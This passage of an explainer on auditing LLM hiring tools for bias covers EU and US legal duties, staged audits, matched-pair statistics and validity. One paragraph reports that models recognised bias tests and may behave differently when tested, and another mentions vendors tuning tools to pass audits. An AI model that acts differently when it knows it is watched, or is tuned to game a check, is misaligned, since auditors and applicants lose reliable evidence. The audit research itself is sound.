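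Connecticut has a similar but less detailed rule. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing does not automatically protect the employer (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

These rules give employers a reason to disclose their tests, but the privilege ruling in *Mobley* gives them a reason to run the tests through lawyers and keep the results secret. An employer probably cannot do both. Workday kept the privilege because it had said only that it did testing, and had said so outside the lawsuit. A company that cited good results in its defence would normally have to let the other side examine them.

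Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but the law does not require a bias audit. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a new law in May 2026, so older guides to the state's testing duties are out of date.

### Three sets of duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the company that provides a general-purpose model, the company that provides a hiring system and the employer that deploys that system.

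Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required model providers to document their models for regulators, including any methods they used to detect biases in their data. Providers must also give information to companies that build on their models, but what the Act lists about the data is only its type, origin and curation, not the bias checks. So a hiring tool vendor may have no right to see evidence about the underlying model that a regulator can demand.

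The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and makes the provider, usually the vendor, responsible for most of the testing. The provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take account of the setting in which employers will use the system. It must test the system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. Where appropriate, it must report in the instructions how the system performs for particular groups. The Act sets no impact ratio, and providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor.

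The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell candidates about it. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It does not have to run its own bias audit.

However, an employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to screen CVs has given the system a high-risk purpose, and the Act then treats the employer as its provider. The employer could therefore take on the full set of testing duties by writing a prompt. It is less clear whether the same applies to a recruiter who pastes two CVs into a chatbot as a one-off.

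The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them for hiring systems to December 2, 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on existing discrimination and data-protection law.

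## How can a model audit be connected to a particular hiring tool?

Regulators and courts want evidence about hiring tools, but most published evidence is about models. An auditor can connect the two by running the same jobs, résumés and signals of group membership through every version of the system, from the base model to the finished tool.

### A staged audit

| Stage | What the auditor runs | What this stage adds |
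|---|---|---|
| 1 | The base model | Pretraining |
| 2 | The instruction-tuned model with a short, generic prompt | The developer's post-training |
| 3 | The same model with the employer's prompt and settings | The employer's instructions |
| 4 | The fine-tuned model with the employer's prompt | The vendor's or employer's data |
| 5 | The whole tool, from uploaded résumé to decision | Other filters and the cut-off |

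The auditor skips stage 4 if the tool has no fine-tuning. At each stage, the auditor measures the gap between the groups and subtracts the gap at the previous stage. A large change suggests where the bias comes from.

**Example – finding the stage**

An auditor tests a tool with résumés that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The numbers are invented, and a positive gap means the tool favours men.

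| Stage | Gap in points | Change | Picks the better-qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.2 | | 53% |
| Instruction-tuned model | −1.5 | −1.7 | 84% |
| Employer's prompt | −1.0 | +0.5 | 86% |
| Fine-tuned model | +4.0 | +5.0 | 88% |
| Whole tool | +4.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

The preference for men appears at the fine-tuning stage, so the vendor should start by examining the fine-tuning data. Rewriting the prompt would probably do little to reduce the preference. The base model's small gap between men and women isn't reassuring, because its answers were mostly random.

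The last column requires extra pairs in which one applicant is clearly better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* proposes a framework of this kind, which tests whether a model finds the better candidate and whether it treats groups equally.

The effect of each stage depends on the stages before it. For example, the employer's prompt might have no effect on the original assistant but a large effect on the fine-tuned model. The auditor can check this by running both models with both prompts, which takes four runs instead of three.

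The résumés must also stay the same throughout. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports an audit of five current models in which rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. But the Black and white names in that part of the test were on different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

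Asking a model to explain its decision can change the disparity an audit measures. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle clues to the applicant's background. Asking for a rationale raised the average disparity from 0.065 to 0.072 when the models compared candidates directly, and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored and shortlisted them. The increases are small, but an auditor who added the request at only one stage would attribute them to that stage rather than to the request.

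### Getting a decision out of a base model

A base model may not answer a yes-or-no question at all. The auditor can instead give it a document in which the next word is the decision, such as a few completed screening forms followed by one that stops after "Decision:". The auditor then reads the probabilities of the two possible words:

chance of advancing = P("advance") / (P("advance") + P("reject")).

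The completed forms need equal numbers of good and bad outcomes for each group, or they will teach the model a preference.

Bone and colleagues used a different solution, restricting the base and post-trained models to the same fixed answer format. They then calculated what economists call a difference in differences:

shift = (older − younger callback rate, after post-training) − (older − younger callback rate, before).

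The format's effect cancels out if it changes everyone's callback rate equally, but not if it affects older applicants more than younger ones in only one of the two versions.

An employer's tool will seldom use the format that suits a base model. The auditor should therefore run the instruction-tuned model twice, once in the base model's format and once as an ordinary chat. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the format, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of post-training. Some format changes seem harmless. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable change in the racial gap when models submitted their decisions through a software command instead of as text.

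The extra runs need not take much computing time. Bone and colleagues made 121,600 calls to each model, and their final evaluation took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

At any stage with a yes-or-no decision, a matched pair provides evidence about which applicant the tool favors only when one advances and the other doesn't. If the names make no difference, applicants with each type of name should advance in about half of those pairs.

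McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. With *b* pairs in which only the man advances and *c* in which only the woman does,

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

**Example – 500 matched pairs**

| | Woman advances | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man advances | 180 | 32 |
| Man rejected | 18 | 270 |

Here χ² = (32 − 18)² / (32 + 18) = 3.92, and the p-value is about 0.048. The tool advances 42.4% of the men and 39.6% of the women, a gap of 2.8 points.

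An auditor who compared the two percentages as if the applicants were unmatched would get a p-value of about 0.37 and might report no bias.

The result in the example is only just significant, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from almost zero to 5.6 points. To measure the gap to within one point either way, the auditor would need about 3,800 pairs, assuming the same share of them disagreed.

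Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. In the example, this lowers χ² to 3.38 and raises the p-value to 0.066, so the finding is no longer significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this correction because it makes the test too cautious. They compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. The uncorrected version's false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% in 29% of them, but never went above 5.4%. The rate for a version called mid-p never exceeded 5%, and this version gives a p-value of 0.049 in the example. The choice of version makes little difference in a large audit such as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, where GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

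The test assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor uses each job advertisement for several pairs, the calculation has to use the advertisement as the unit of analysis, or it will overstate the evidence.

A gap can be significant at stage 4 but not at stage 3 even when the two gaps are nearly equal, such as 2.8 and 2.6 points, so a difference in significance does not show that fine-tuning changed anything. To test for a change, the auditor can score each pair at both stages, giving +1 if only the man advances, −1 if only the woman does and 0 otherwise, then subtract the stage 3 score from the stage 4 score. The average of these differences is the change in the gap, and their spread gives its standard error.

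### Applicants for teaching jobs

Real application files make a test like this much more realistic. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

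The researchers built a simple screening tool by prompting a language model. They gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It wrote a summary of the candidate, then rated them from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and whether they should be hired.

The researchers first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. When only a 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants did better and the gender gap nearly vanished. With a pass mark of 3, there was almost no gap of either kind. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not separate the model's bias from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

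To separate the two, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 6,408. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random from three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Because a model that failed to detect the applicant's race or gender would look unbiased, they then asked the models to state both for each applicant. The answers mostly matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

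Across eight models, women got moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally got higher ratings than white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the models as "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". Gaebler and colleagues' *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* covers 11 models and reports gaps in hiring rates of a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest pass marks.

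The pattern held in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. It also held when they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. They did not repeat these checks on the other models.

One model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave unusable answers 25.7% of the time, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. When an answer is unusable, a real hiring tool might send the applicant to a recruiter or drop the applicant without notice. An auditor should therefore count unusable answers by group before discarding them.

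Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bias. If a tool deletes every name and pronoun before the model reads the application, an audit that changes only names and pronouns will find no bias. That result is correct for names and pronouns, but the tool could still score people lower because of other traces of race or gender. When the researchers removed the obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the differences in pass rates hardly changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately. For this reason, they call a correspondence audit a typically conservative measure of disparate impact.

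The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to another task or pool of applicants. Their study covers stage 2 of the staged audit, using a detailed prompt and unusually realistic applications. An employer with a similar prompt could learn something from the result. But the study included no base models, so it could not test the researchers' hypothesis that post-training caused the gaps. It also did not test any employer's finished tool.

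### How much should a result change one's mind?

A flag from an audit is strong evidence only if the audit flags discriminatory tools much more often than other tools. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before × (rate of that result among discriminatory tools / rate among other tools).

**Example – 100 tools**

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 hiring tools discriminate. An audit of the base models flags the models behind 80% of the discriminatory tools and 60% of the others. A test of the tools themselves flags 90% of the discriminatory tools and 10% of the others.

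| Audit | Discriminatory tools flagged | Other tools flagged | Chance that a flagged tool discriminates | Chance that a clean tool discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model | 24 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 24/66 ≈ 36% | 6/34 ≈ 18% |
| The tool itself | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 27/34 ≈ 79% | 3/66 ≈ 5% |

A flag on the base model raises the chance that the hiring tool discriminates from 30% to only 36%, because the audit flags most models anyway. A clean result is rarer and, with these rates, more informative, but the chance that the tool discriminates is still nearly one in five.

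That advantage of a clean result depends on the upstream audit's flag rates. If the audit flagged 20% of the models behind discriminatory tools and 15% of the rest, a tool built on a flagged model would still have a 36% chance of being discriminatory. A clean result would lower the chance only to 29%.

Nobody seems to know the real rates. To estimate them, researchers would need to measure the behaviour of many tools and audit the base model behind each one. Until then, a critic who cites a stereotype score as strong evidence against a tool is assuming that the score distinguishes between tools far better than anyone has shown.

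Three independent flags, each with the rates in the example, would raise the chance to about 50%. Repeating the upstream audit in three slightly different forms would raise it less, because template audits of the same model share most of their weaknesses and so are not independent.

The value of a clean result from the tool itself also depends on whether the audit could have detected a bias large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in their data. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so the audit could easily have missed a real bias that small. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. This is decent evidence against large effects of names on the five models they tested,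 but not against small ones.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran put the same application in a prompt under four names, the models always ranked all four equally. When asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for prompts that mixed applications of different quality. The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. An auditor of a ranking tool will still learn more by placing the matched résumés in separate batches, among ordinary ones.

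### Which conditions have to match

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when an experimental result from one place applies in another, a property they call transportability. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to such a conclusion and seldom state the assumptions that would justify it.

In their simplest case, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effects from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages. For a hiring audit, the equivalent is

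gap at the employer = Σ (gap for each type of applicant in the test) × (that type's share of the employer's applicants).

Suppose a model's gap is 1 point for experienced applicants and 5 points for school-leavers. If 80% of the applicants in a test are experienced and the rest are school-leavers, the average gap is 1.8 points. At an employer where those proportions are reversed, the expected gap is 4.2 points.

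The calculation assumes that the two settings differ only in their mix of applicants. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark every point where the settings might differ. In the example, only the applicants' experience is marked. An employer that uses another prompt or fine-tunes the model changes how a résumé becomes a decision, so the decision must be marked too, and reweighting the applicants cannot correct for that difference.

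A template audit is harder to connect to a hiring tool. Its outcome is a job title and the tool's outcome is a decision, so there is no common effect to carry over from the audit to the tool.

The auditor also has to choose the right applicant characteristics to weight by. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of language skill, which may be related to a treatment's effect in a trial only because it goes with age. If New Yorkers differ from the trial's participants only in learning the language younger, weighting by language skill would give the wrong answer. Weighting by résumé length could fail in the same way if the model responds to seniority rather than length, and one employer's applicants write longer résumés at the same level of seniority.

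| Difference between the test and the tool | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Mix of applicants or jobs | Reweight, if the test covered every type |
| Cut-off | Recalculate from the scores |
| Prompt, answer format or number of applicants per prompt | Run the test again |
| Model version or fine-tuning | Run the test again |
| How a résumé reveals the applicant's group | Run the test again with realistic signals |

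The audit should also use the employer's own job advertisements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that the wording of job advertisements strongly affected the bias it measured, and its four-stage audit protocol begins by scoring the advertisements' vocabulary.

Even if an audit matches the conditions in which a hiring tool is used, it doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, which is what one wants to know, from the measurement used in its place. They describe health-care software that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicted their costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, so the software missed many of them.

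For a hiring audit, the construct is unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants by this tool. Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity raise some practical questions about any proposed measure of it:

- Does it include the qualifications and the decision? If not, it leaves out most of the construct (content validity).
- Does it agree with a measure that is already known to work (convergent validity)? Agreement between two unproven measures can give false security, for example if both use arrests to stand for crimes.
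- Does it also rise and fall with something unrelated, such as the model's reading ability (discriminant validity)?
- Does it predict outcomes that it does not itself contain, such as the gaps in the finished tool (predictive validity)?

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. A stage 3 test with the employer's prompt and real résumés can be quite good evidence about a tool even if the auditor never sees stage 5. A stereotype score is much weaker evidence, mainly because of what it leaves out.

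### What the auditor needs access to

The early stages are the easiest to test and the least informative about the tool. Stage 1 requires a base model that the developer has released. Stage 2 requires only an ordinary paid account. Stage 3 requires the employer's exact prompt, its settings and the way it formats résumés.

Only the vendor or employer can give an auditor access to stages 4 and 5. The auditor has to be able to submit invented applicants and see their scores, the cut-off and the decisions, but does not need to see the fine-tuned model's weights. A test account may have different settings from the live one, which the auditor can check by resubmitting some past applications and comparing the new scores with those on record.

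If the vendor will allow only one test, it should be of the whole tool, because applicants are affected only by its final output. A vendor that wants to fix a bias also needs tests of the earlier stages, which help to explain it. For example, Steed and colleagues' regression pointed to the fine-tuning data, which a test of the finished classifier alone could not have done.

Outsiders without the vendor's help can send matched applications to real vacancies, as economists do. But they see only who gets a reply, which depends on the recruiters' decisions as well as the tool's, and the applications take up employers' time. Outsiders can also request records from public employers. The Texas district had to release its application files, and a request might also produce a prompt or a contract, though it might not.

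### When a result goes out of date

An audit result applies to one version of a tool. Gaebler and colleagues list the exact version of every model they tested and the date on which the list was current. The name "GPT-4o" alone would not have identified the version, since a developer can release several versions under one name. A newer model may even have the opposite bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no significant gap in 2026.

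The employer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes or retrains the model or edits the prompt, and whenever the employer changes the cut-off or starts using the tool for a different kind of job. With a yearly audit, any of these changes can go untested for months. The simplest approach is to run a fixed set of matched résumés through the old and new versions before switching. The auditor should keep some of the résumés secret so that the vendor cannot tune the tool to pass.

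A different result on the second run may still not mean that the tool has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change almost certainly due more to the measure than to the teaching. Language models can also rate the same application differently from one run to the next. An auditor can measure this variation by running the audit twice on the old version. If the gap moves from 1 point to 3 between those runs, the same move after an update is no evidence that the update had an effect.
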